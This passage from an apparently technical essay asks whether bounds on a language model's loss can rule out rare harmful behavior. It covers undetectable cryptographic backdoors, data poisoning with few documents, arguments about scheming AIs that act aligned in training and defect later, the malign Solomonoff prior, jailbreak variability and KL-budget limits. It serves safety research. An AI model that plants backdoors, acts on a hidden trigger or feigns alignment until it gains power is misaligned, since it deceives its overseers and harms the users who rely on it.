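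In real training runs, they found that the extra loss instead followed a fractional power of the poisoned share, and the power changed with model size and training length. They used larger shares of poison than Souly and colleagues and didn't test for backdoors. Their results support the idea that a little poison hardly affects the loss on clean text, but we can't use them to work out the effect of 250 documents.

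### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the cases so far, the average hasn't revealed rare behavior because it gives rare contexts too little weight, but someone who knew where to look could still find that behavior. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models even an extensive search would not find it.

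Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's own test data, but the company has a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants by making a tiny change to any application.

One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a key mark a message in a way that others can check but not forge. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Anyone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes that forging signatures is computationally infeasible, as cryptographers generally believe. Under that assumption, the two classifiers have practically the same error rate on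 new data.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect all of the classifier's parameters and training data. The company follows the agreed training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers only a few simple kinds of classifier and relies on a different cryptographic assumption.

Anyone with the model and its training data can compute a compression bound efficiently. If the bound were reliably looser for classifiers with the backdoor, computing it would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. In this construction, a tight bound therefore can't be evidence that a classifier has no backdoor.

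These results are about classifiers trained by someone acting in bad faith. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors, or that anyone has put one into a language model.

Backdoors from poisoned data are easier to uncover, at least in principle. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only by labeling its training examples according to whether they contain a trigger. If training on a certain number of these examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognizes them too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

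Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when learning the rule was as hard as solving a known cryptographic problem. The argument doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, because those constructions don't depend on labels.

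The defender needs labeled examples that include triggered inputs, and Kaneko notes that attackers can make those hard to obtain by keeping triggers rare. In the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, the defender would have to find 250 documents among 260 billion tokens. A defender with enough triggered inputs could also measure the model's behavior on them directly, however rare they were in the training text.

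## Whether a short description rules out hidden exceptions

Rare misbehavior hardly changes a model's average loss, but a compression bound also establishes that the model has a short description. Someone might hope that this rules out rare misbehavior by itself. The argument has four steps:

1. A model gets a good bound only if it predicts well and fits into a short file.
2. Any behavior that doesn't follow from the model's general patterns needs its own entry in the file, which costs bits.
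3. A short file has room for a limited number of such entries.
4. So the model predicts well mostly because of general patterns, and we can expect the same patterns to hold in rare contexts, including dangerous ones.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth holds for a large number of unrelated exceptions but fails for a single rule that rarely applies.

### How many exceptions fit

The 2-bit copy of LLaMA2-7B takes up about 14 billion bits, and its bound covers the 1.2 trillion contexts in Amber. Suppose a model follows a general pattern except in k contexts, chosen arbitrarily from n. There are roughly (en/k)^k ways to choose them, so listing them takes about k log₂(en/k) bits. Even if the whole file were such a list, it could cover only about 1.2 billion contexts, or one in a thousand. The model must handle the rest with something much shorter than a list.

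The number-sequence experiment by Lotfi and colleagues supports this part of the argument. In it, coarser rounding made GPT-2 Small forget random sequences far sooner than structured ones. They compare this with Jin and colleagues' earlier finding that smaller models can still pick up patterns from their context after losing the ability to recall facts.

However, the file had enough room for the random sequences, so they must have been lost because rounding damaged the parameters that stored them. If there were 984 of them with 30 integers each, the same as for the structured ones, they contained 29,520 integers. At 15 bits or fewer per integer, they need at most about 440,000 bits. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, so even one bit per parameter would provide nearly 300 times as much space as the sequences need. The experiment also didn't include a model that almost always follows one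 pattern but departs from it in a few recognizable situations, which is the case that matters for safety.

### What one rule costs

The instruction "When someone asks whether lye is safe to eat, say that a spoonful is harmless" fits easily into a thousand bits of plain text. It can be this short because the model already has the concepts of lye and eating.

The penalty for LLaMA2-7B is about 1.15 bits per token, by the estimate in the section on compression, and it grows with the square root of the description length. A small percentage increase in the length therefore raises the penalty by half that percentage. For a thousand extra bits, the increase is

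1.15 × ½ × 1,000 / (1.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per token.

The tighter inequality from Finzi and colleagues gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Lotfi and colleagues report their bound to two decimal places, so it would take about 240,000 such rules to change the last digit by one.

If questions about eating lye make up one context in a million, the rule covers 1.2 million contexts in Amber. The table compares its cost with the cost of listing contexts one by one:

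| What the file stores in addition | Bits | Increase in the penalty (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 1,000 | 0.00000004 |
| A list of the 1.2 million contexts it covers | 26 million | 0.001 |
| An arbitrary list of a billion contexts | 12 billion | 0.41 |

Encoding the rule in a neural network may take more bits than stating it in English, but even a million bits would add only 0.00004 to the penalty.

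In practice, a hidden exception might not change the computed penalty. Finzi and colleagues calculate the description length as the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, so it is the same whatever the parameters do. Lotfi and colleagues also compress the rounded file with gzip, a general-purpose program that shortens repeated strings of data, but gzip would not reveal a rule spread across many parameters.

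If the training text contains examples of the rule, storing it can improve the bound. Over Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens, the extra penalty adds up to about 50,000 bits. If the rule reduces the loss by 10 bits each time it correctly predicts a token, 5,000 such tokens, or one in every 240 million, offset the penalty. Someone compressing a model to get the lowest possible bound would then have a reason to keep the rule, however harmful it is.

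### Whether training favors shorter descriptions

The bound can't distinguish a model with the rule from one without it, but the prior behind the bound gives them very different weights. Each extra bit halves a model's weight, so a thousand-bit rule divides it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If training produced models with probability proportional to these weights, a rule that nothing in the training text supports would almost never appear.

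The theorem holds no matter how training chooses a model, so it doesn't assume that training favors short descriptions. That claim would need separate evidence.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About 9,000 of the 10,000 possible first numbers probably never came up in training, so about 9,000 programs like "add the numbers, unless the first is 7,341, in which case answer 0" fit the training data perfectly. Each needs 13 more bits than plain addition to specify its number, plus perhaps 20 for the rest of the exception. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, these programs together have about a millionth of the weight of plain addition. If training did follow these weights, plain addition would be far more likely than all of them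 combined.

The evidence that training behaves this way is limited. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith cites work by Mingard, who found that randomly chosen parameters in a small network are more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. Carlsmith hasn't examined the work in depth. He suspects that a theoretical result often cited in its support is nearly empty, because we can turn any probability distribution over parameters into a code that gives the most likely functions the shortest descriptions.

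Belrose and Pope make a similar criticism. They argue that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient code, it is just another word for "likely", and our intuitions about simplicity can't tell us which models are likely. To find out, we would have to study what real training tends to produce.

### Bad behavior that costs no extra bits

A hidden exception could be an extra clause attached to a good rule, but it could also come from a different main rule that gives the same results almost everywhere. For example, "say what the listener will believe" agrees with "tell the truth" wherever listeners know the truth. Neither rule is the other with an exception added, and it isn't obvious which is shorter.

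Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed an extreme version of this idea. It concerns the Solomonoff prior, which weights every possible computer program by its length, in the same way as the prior behind the bound. An idealized predictor could combine the predictions of all programs according to these weights, discarding the programs that turn out to be wrong. Christiano argued that its predictions might become untrustworthy at exactly the moments when they matter. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*:

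1. Some very short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in it.
2. These beings could work out that their universe is a short program, and that someone elsewhere may be using such programs to make predictions.
3. If they care about what happens elsewhere, they have a reason to control their program's output. They would predict accurately for as long as it takes to gain influence, then give a false prediction when an important decision depends on it.

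Xu estimates that it takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify a universe with intelligent life. He guesses that the observations available to someone making an important decision with the predictor would contain at least a million bytes of information, so a program that describes those observations directly would be much longer than one that specifies such a universe.

Xu considers the objection that a predictor accurate for the first N steps and bad afterward must be more complicated than one that stays accurate, so it should have less weight. He replies that the switch adds no bits because nobody has to write it into the program. It follows from the aims of the simulated beings, who would choose to be accurate first and deceptive later.

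Michael Cohen raises a different problem in the discussion of his *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The beings can't observe which events in their universe determine the program's output. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and intelligence wouldn't help the beings guess which is right.

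Christiano answers that the beings can ignore output rules they can't influence and try to influence many of the others at once. He also points out that a program that predicts a camera's recordings by simulating our universe would need its own complicated rule for finding the camera. The beings could even try with a probability of only 1%, for a penalty of only 7 bits. Cohen thinks goal-directed beings wouldn't act on wild guesses, and the two did not reach agreement.

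They disagree about whether these programs have enough weight to matter, but the predictor's guaranteed loss wouldn't rule them out. If a program of K bits matches the true source, the predictor gives every text at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability, so its total expected excess loss is at most K bits, however long the text. The average excess per token shrinks towards zero as the text grows. But if K is a million bytes, the total could include 400,000 predictions that give the correct token a one-in-a-million chance, and the guarantee doesn't limit when those happen.

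This scenario can't occur in a language model, which does a fixed amount of computation for each token and couldn't simulate a universe. A critic commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* says that arguments about trained networks never rely on simulated life. Carlsmith also gives such unbounded arguments little weight. But Xu's reply to the short-description argument applies to any system whose bad behavior follows from something the system needs anyway, whether or not it simulates a universe.

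### Simplicity and scheming

The more practical version concerns schemers, Carlsmith's term for AI systems that behave well in training because they want power later. Evan Hubinger and others have argued that training might favor schemers because their goals can be simpler. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to behave well until it has power, so training could lead to the simplest of these goals. An AI that values good behavior for its own sake needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions honestly.

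Carlsmith estimates how much simpler a schemer could be. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million parameters on average, so leaving one out would save no more than a millionth of the model. But a schemer still needs the concept to understand what its trainers want, so it can save parameters only in how it marks one of its existing concepts as its goal. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes about 50 bits, so at one bit per parameter, the saving is at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

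Schemers might also need extra machinery. *Scheming AIs* mentions the resources they spend reasoning about training and checking whether it is time to defect. Carlsmith also objects to the argument on the grounds that, if training selected for simplicity above everything else, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen because that goal has a shorter description. He doubts this would happen. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

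Such a small difference is also poor evidence that a model is not a schemer. For LLaMA2-7B, 50 bits would change the penalty by about 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token. We could not use either the bound or an intuitive preference for simple models to determine which of the two kinds of goal the model has.

Belrose and Pope reject the argument for schemers altogether, along with a related argument that schemers are likely because there are more of them. They say the same kind of counting would lead us to expect the addition network to memorize its examples, since nearly all functions that fit the examples are wrong elsewhere. Yet such networks learn to add. In the comments, Hubinger replies that we should count programs instead of functions and give shorter programs more weight. A simple pattern is then favored because so many programs produce it, including versions of the shortest program with useless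 code added.

Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle cue. This is a reason to doubt that scheming arises by accident. But networks can still learn sudden changes, because models trained by Souly and colleagues learned from only 250 poisoned documents to write gibberish after a short trigger phrase.

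Hubinger considers this kind of deception unlikely in models trained only to predict text and is more worried about later training. That training usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, as it did for the chat versions of LLaMA2, so the penalty would be practically the same with or without a rule the model learned then.

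## What low loss does predict, and where similar models differ

Low average loss predicts a model's common behavior much better than its rare behavior. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, and where harmful text is common, a model with low enough loss will reproduce some of it.

### Loss and ability

The section on contexts mentioned four GPT-2 models whose expected loss, as Lotfi and colleagues estimated it, had a correlation of 97.9% with their accuracy on other language tasks. The accuracy is an average over three tests in which a model has to supply a word missing from a passage. The table compares it with the token-level bounds for the same models:

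| GPT-2 model, parameters | Average accuracy | Proved upper bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 72.3% | 7.61 |
| 345 million | 78.3% | 8.50 |
| 762 million | 80.5% | 10.47 |
| 1,542 million | 81.9% | none published |

The logarithm of the parameter count has a 97.3% correlation with these accuracies, so the loss adds almost nothing to what we would guess from the models' size. The 99.1% correlation with perplexity is even less surprising, because it only means that models with a lower loss on one collection of text also have a lower loss on five others.

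For the three GPT-2 models that have a proved bound, the bound gets looser as the models get more accurate, as it did for the LLaMA models. The model with the tightest bound is therefore the least accurate of the three.

A better test of the link between loss and ability is to raise a model's loss on one kind of text and check whether the matching ability suffers. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They used a classifier to find the medical text, then excluded it from training by either dropping whole documents or ignoring individual tokens.

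The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation. Computation grows roughly with the square of model size in this kind of training, so the matching unfiltered model would have about 21 million parameters, fewer than any model in the experiment.

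Filtering raised the loss on medical text and also reduced medical ability. After further training to answer questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter models with filtered data scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They showed no noticeable decline in other subjects. The token-filtered model's written answers to common health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a smaller effect on both the answers and the loss.

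Rathi and Radford included these tests because token filtering acts directly on the loss, which could make loss a misleading measure of ability. The tests only work at the largest size, because the smaller models did too badly on the questions even without filtering. Still, they are stronger evidence than the GPT-2 correlations, because the filtered and unfiltered models are the same size and differ only in their training text. The tests also link an ability to the loss on the matching kind of text. Loss averaged over all text would reflect a change in medical ability only in proportion to how much of the text is medical.

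### A lower limit on harm

The inequality that limits the probability of a harmful reply from above, d(P(A)‖Q(A)) ≤ ε, also limits it from below. Suppose that half of the source's replies to some prompt are harmful. The inequality then becomes

−½ ln(4 Q(A)(1 − Q(A))) ≤ ε,

and solving it gives

Q(A) ≥ ½ (1 − √(1 − e^(−2ε))).

With an excess loss of 0.1 nats per reply, the right-hand side is 28.7%. No model with that excess loss on this prompt can write harmful replies less often than that, whatever its developers intended. The table gives the lowest possible Q(A) for other cases:

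| Harmful share of the source's replies, P(A) | ε = 0.01 nats | ε = 0.1 nats | ε = 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 28.7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 1.7% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 0.00002% | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |

The limit is strong when the harm is common and the excess loss over the whole reply is small, and it quickly becomes negligible otherwise. For the best public model, the estimate in an earlier section was 37 nats of excess loss for a 500-token reply, which makes the limit about 10⁻³³ even if half of the source's replies are harmful. This inequality therefore doesn't show that low loss forces today's models to reproduce harm in long replies.

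The limit is much tighter if the first token determines whether the reply is harmful, because then only the excess loss on that token matters. An excess of 37 nats over 500 tokens averages 0.074 nats per token. If the first token had this average excess and half of the source's replies were harmful, at least 31% of the model's replies would be harmful.

We can also calculate how much a model's loss rises when it declines dangerous requests. If half of the source's replies to such requests are harmful and the model cuts the share to 1%, its excess loss on the reply is at least 1.6 nats. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.003 nats per token. If one in a million prompts is of this kind, the average loss rises by 3 × 10⁻⁹ nats per token, far too small to measure. So a model can have a very low average loss and still decline nearly every dangerous request.

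### A theorem about harmful training text

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) make a general version of this argument in *Mission Impossible*. They prove a generalization bound and conclude from it that a well-trained model will reproduce harmful behavior present in its training text. The theorem is about base models, before any safety training.

They split each prompt into a concept and a query. In a request for a cake recipe, the concept is the cake recipe and the query is the way of asking for it. The source, which they call the world, gives each prompt a probability distribution over replies. They assume that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, and that these are a tiny fraction of all texts. The query can change only how likely each possible reply is.

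A concept counts as harmful if, however someone asks about it, at least a share 1 − η of the source's replies are harmful, where η is a small number such as 10%. If most web pages that discuss eating lye warn against it, then eating lye is not a harmful concept, and the theorem doesn't apply to questions about it. Here α is the share of prompts in the source that have a harmful concept, not the amount of prediction smoothing.

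The loss in the theorem is the total variation distance between the source's replies and the model's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of replies. Because this distance lies between 0 and 1, the proof needs no smoothing. The definition also implies that a model's probability of a harmful reply is at least the source's probability minus the distance.

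The theorem considers a distribution over models instead of a single one. Let π be the distribution chosen before training, ρ the one after training, and n the number of training prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average distance on new prompts from the same source exceeds the average distance on the training prompts by at most

ϱ = √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This has the same form as the compression penalty, with a divergence between distributions over models in place of the description length. To get a statement about harmful prompts, Su and colleagues divide by their share, as we did for rare contexts:

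average distance on harmful prompts ≤ (average distance on training prompts + ϱ) / α.

Suppose η is 10%, a tenth of all prompts have harmful concepts, and the sum in the brackets is 0.01. The average distance on harmful prompts is then at most 0.1, so the model writes harmful replies to those prompts at least 80% of the time on average. If only one prompt in a hundred has a harmful concept, the limit on the average distance rises to 1 and the theorem gives no information.

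They call the bound non-vacuous because they estimate that ϱ is less than 1. They estimate that KL(ρ‖π) grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and that the number of training prompts is far larger. But when harmful prompts are rare, a guarantee about them requires a much smaller ϱ. If α is 0.001 and η is 10%, ϱ must be below 0.0009 even if the model matches the source perfectly on its training prompts. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a divergence of one nat per parameter, that requires about 4 × 10¹⁵ training prompts, over three thousand times the number of tokens in Amber.

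The distance on the training prompts is a bigger problem. Nobody can measure it, because that would require the source's probabilities for whole replies. Su and colleagues expect it to be small because training minimizes log loss, and by Pinsker's inequality the distance is at most √(ε/2), where ε is the excess loss in nats per reply. An excess of 0.1 nats limits the distance to 0.22, so if half of the source's replies are harmful, at least 27.6% of the model's must be. The exact minimum is close to this, at 28.7%. Above 2 nats, the inequality no longer limits the distance, because the distance can't exceed 1 anyway.

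For long replies, the real distance between the model and the source is probably close to 1. If the model gave nearly every reply a probability e³⁷ times lower than the source does, the distance would differ from 1 by less than one part in a million billion. Most of that distance could come from slightly wrong probabilities for harmless wording, as in the section on the upper limit. The theorem could avoid this by counting only the difference in how often the model's and the source's replies are harmful. Someone would then have to know both rates for each training prompt, and anyone who knew the model's rate would already have measured the behavior directly.

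So the theorem describes an ideal model that has nearly learned the distribution of whole replies. Its conclusion is still plausible for real base models, for empirical reasons. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues described earlier, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 69% of harmful requests.

Su and colleagues also argue that someone can always find a prompt that gets around safety training. They assume that safety training leaves the model able to produce the harmful replies it learned earlier. If they are right, changing the training text is more reliable than safety training.

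### Removing the text

If models write harmful things because their training text contains them, models trained without that text should be much worse at writing them. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment supports this prediction. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on knowledge related to biological threats.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Many of these documents must have been harmless, since they deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little.

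O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions from the same fields whose answers are not dangerous in themselves. Ordinary multiple choice was unreliable, since always choosing the longest answer gave 46% on four-way questions. So they also scored each possible answer separately by how well the model predicted its text, corrected for length. This score is a log loss on a few specific words. The filtered models did no better than chance on it, and their general abilities showed no apparent decline.

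Filtering was also hard to undo. The researchers trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of scientific text from the removed field, for up to 10,000 steps. Filtering held up far better than safeguards added after ordinary training, which the paper says can consistently be undone within several hundred steps. This fits the assumption by Su and colleagues that safety training leaves the harmful knowledge in place.

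But the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions about biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract with each question. Low loss on ordinary text requires a model to use what it has just read, and that skill works for any subject. A model that can search the web could therefore recover some of what the filter removed.

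Small amounts of leftover text may also be enough. Rathi and Radford recall that people could get basic French out of GPT-2 even though its training pages were in English, with an occasional snippet of French. Similarly, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, from an earlier section, 250 documents were enough to teach a behavior. Filters also miss some harmful text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) mentions earlier work that found harmful examples even in datasets of educational text.

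Instead of removing text, developers can add safety-related text during pretraining. The same paper varied when this text was introduced and found that models benefited in ordinary use if it began at the start or one-fifth of the way through training. It also describes a 2023 study in which Korbak and colleagues used human preferences while pretraining small models, which produced less toxic text than models that were only fine-tuned afterwards.

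Filtering training data may make some kinds of safety training harder. Several studies that Rathi and Radford cite found that models trained on less toxic text produced less toxic text but were harder to train to respond well to toxic prompts. In Rathi and Radford's own experiments, though, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. The results may differ because toxicity is a manner of writing and medicine is a body of knowledge, but the experiments don't settle this.

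A generalization bound would not reflect the safety benefit of removing a field from the training text. A bound computed on the filtered text covers no contexts from that field, so it gives no information about how the model behaves there. A bound computed on the original text would be slightly looser for the filtered model, which has a higher loss on the removed field. This would make the safer model look worse, as with the chat versions of LLaMA2.

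### Models that differ only by chance

Changing the training text in the filtering experiments led to large changes in behavior. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much behavior varies when the text stays the same, using base models of one billion parameters. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

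Chang and colleagues started from 25 data recipes, or ways of collecting, cleaning and mixing training text. For each recipe, an earlier project had pretrained three models that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different random order each time, which produced 150 models.

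Every model then wrote 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. A model's compliance rate on a prompt is the share of its replies that were not refusals. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how strongly their compliance rates correlate across prompts, after correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt.

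| What the two models share | Average correlation | Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The prompts that break a model are so specific to its pretraining run that the researchers could identify the run from a second copy that had the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They matched all 75 correctly, and 50 random prompts were enough to find the right run 98% of the time.

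A model's average compliance rate across all the prompts depends much more on the data. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in this average, the pretraining run for 32%, and the random order of the safety training for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the recipe's share is 12% to 70%. Chance still affects the average enough that comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order from the full set of models 23.4% of the time.

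The paper also reports that the main recipe's three pretraining runs had an average loss of 2.655, presumably in nats per token, on eleven collections of held-out text. Across all the recipes, the standard deviation in loss between runs of the same recipe was 0.0125, so two such runs typically differ by about 0.014, or half a percent of the loss. The main recipe's three runs had an average score of 57.9% on ten standard benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points between runs.

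Runs with practically the same loss and the same general ability still fail on noticeably different prompts after identical safety training. No existing bound could tell these runs apart, since the certified gap of 1.8 nats in the illustration by Finzi and colleagues is more than a hundred times the typical difference in loss between two runs. Even a much tighter bound would not help, because jailbreak prompts are so rare in ordinary web text.

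Differences in loss this small don't even show which model is more capable. Chang and colleagues pretrained four more models with the main recipe. The model with the lowest loss, 2.6480, had the lowest benchmark score, 56.8%, while the model with the highest score, 58.1%, had a loss of 2.6489.

Two of these four runs reused the seed of an existing model. Reusing the seed barely made the results more alike, with a correlation of 0.844 compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds. Small random differences in how graphics processors calculate are enough to change the course of training. In a separate check, runs with the same seed already had different parameters after the first step. A developer who retrains a model from the same data and seed therefore can't assume that an old safety test still applies in detail.

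The models still have much in common at a correlation of 0.811. Among the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, a model from another run of the same recipe complied only about 7% less often. Part of this agreement comes from the prompts themselves, because some requests are harder for any model to refuse and some ways of wrapping them work on nearly all models. When the researchers subtracted these shared effects on a subset of 1,212 prompts, the difference between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

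Earlier researchers had found similar effects in other kinds of models and called this underspecification, meaning that the data and the loss don't determine which of many equally good models training will find. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that models differing only in their random seed could have nearly the same accuracy but disagree on individual predictions and on measures of bias. To study this, researchers built MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, collections of language models pretrained repeatedly with different seeds. Neither included a model trained to refuse requests. In the older BERT models, changing the pretraining seed affected answers on ordinary tasks less than changing the fine-tuning seed did, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks.

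The judge in this experiment often mistook refusals for compliance. In a sample from the 150 models, it counted 54.9% of replies as compliance, while human labelers counted 29.7%. The researchers therefore labeled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. With these labels, sharing a pretraining run still raised the correlation, by 0.156 rather than the 0.203 found with the judge's labels, but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294.

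The prompts were also deliberately adversarial. Models from different runs of the main recipe agreed more closely on plain harmful requests than on the adversarial ones. Their correlation on the plain requests was 0.890, compared with 0.990 for models from the same run. On ordinary users' prompts, the differences might be even smaller, or of another kind.

All the models come from one family and have at most a billion parameters. The difference between runs was slightly larger at 150 and 300 million parameters than at one billion, but three sizes are too few to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Testing that would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different initial parameters, and each run took about 15,000 GPU hours.

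## Assumptions that would turn a loss guarantee into one about behavior

Two models with nearly the same average loss can fail on different prompts, so an upper bound on how often a model does something harmful requires an assumption beyond low loss. Several theorems provide such an assumption, though most were developed for other problems.

### Capping the ratio

The simplest assumption is that the model never makes a harmful reply much more likely than the source does. Suppose that for every reply y in the harmful set A,

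Q(y) ≤ e^M P(y).

Summing over the replies in A gives Q(A) ≤ e^M P(A). With M = 5, the model writes harmful replies at most about 148 times as often as the source, so a rate of one in a billion can rise to about one in seven million. If we score each harmful reply by how bad it is, the model's expected harm is also at most e^M times the source's.

Low loss doesn't imply such a cap, because log loss only limits an average of ln P/Q over the source's text. The certified models can't satisfy one in general. In the earlier example, the smoothing in Finzi and colleagues' proof keeps every token's probability at 2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. If the source gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹², the ratio Q/P is at least two million, and if the source gives it zero, the ratio is infinite.

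Caps on single tokens also multiply over a reply. If the model never raises any token's probability by more than about 5% (0.05 nats), M is still 25 for a 500-token reply, which allows the probability of the whole reply to rise by a factor of e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰.

We can cap the rate of harmful replies relative to a reference model's rate by drawing ten replies from that model and letting any procedure pick one. The chosen reply can be harmful only if at least one of the ten is, so its chance of being harmful is at most ten times that of a single reply from the reference model, even if the procedure always picks the worst one. To get an absolute limit, we also need to know how often the reference model writes harmful replies.

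### A budget for departing from a base model

Developers usually limit departures from a reference model in a weaker way. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a high score, called the reward. During this training they also penalize the reverse divergence KL(Q‖P), where P is now the base model. This divergence is the average of ln(Q/P) over the trained model's own replies, and developers can estimate it because they can compute both models' probabilities.

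Grouping the replies into harmful and harmless, as for the forward divergence, gives d(Q(A)‖P(A)) ≤ B, where B is the budget in nats for a whole reply. The table compares the result with a ratio cap:

| Base model, P(A) | Ratio cap, M = 1 | Reverse divergence, B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |
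| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 1 nat, harm that the base model produces once in a billion replies can rise to 5.9% of replies. The logarithm of this 59-million-fold increase is 17.9 nats, but it counts toward the budget only in the 5.9% of replies that are harmful. Making the harm a thousand times rarer in the base model barely lowers this maximum, which depends on P(A) only through its logarithm. A finite budget rules out any text that the base model gives zero probability, but language models give almost every text some probability.

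The budget is even less useful if a few replies can do far more damage than the rest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a similar problem with rewards, namely how much a model can raise its average reward within a small reverse-divergence budget. The answer depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the base model. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0, some model earns an arbitrarily high average reward within an arbitrarily small budget.

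Their construction works equally well with harm in place of reward. Let p be the base model's probability of a reply with harm above t, and raise it to c/t. These replies now contribute at least c to the average harm. The cost is about

(c/t) × ln(c/(t·p)) nats.

Suppose p = 1/t², and take c = 1 and t = 1,000,000. Raising the probability of extreme harm from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ then takes about 0.000013 nats and adds at least one unit of average harm. With a larger t, the same increase in average harm takes even fewer nats. If instead p = e^(−t), the logarithm grows as fast as t, so the increase still takes about c nats. In this light-tailed case, limiting the change to a small number of nats does keep average harm close to the base model's.

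Kwa and colleagues tested the scores of two open reward models, which judge replies during training. Most of their evidence pointed to light tails, though one set of scores, for random token sequences, was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores, but using the best one in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So they didn't find the problem in practice, although they searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also say that training need not find the models they prove exist.

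These tests don't measure harm. The researchers warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and give financial returns as an example. It seems plausible that the damage from chatbot replies is also heavy-tailed, since most harmful replies affect one person and a few could affect many, but they provide no data on this.

### The base model is only an imitation

A tight KL budget keeps the final model close to the base model, but not necessarily to the text the base model learned from. Log loss limits KL(text‖base), and the penalty limits KL(final‖base). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that these two limits together put no limit on KL(final‖text).

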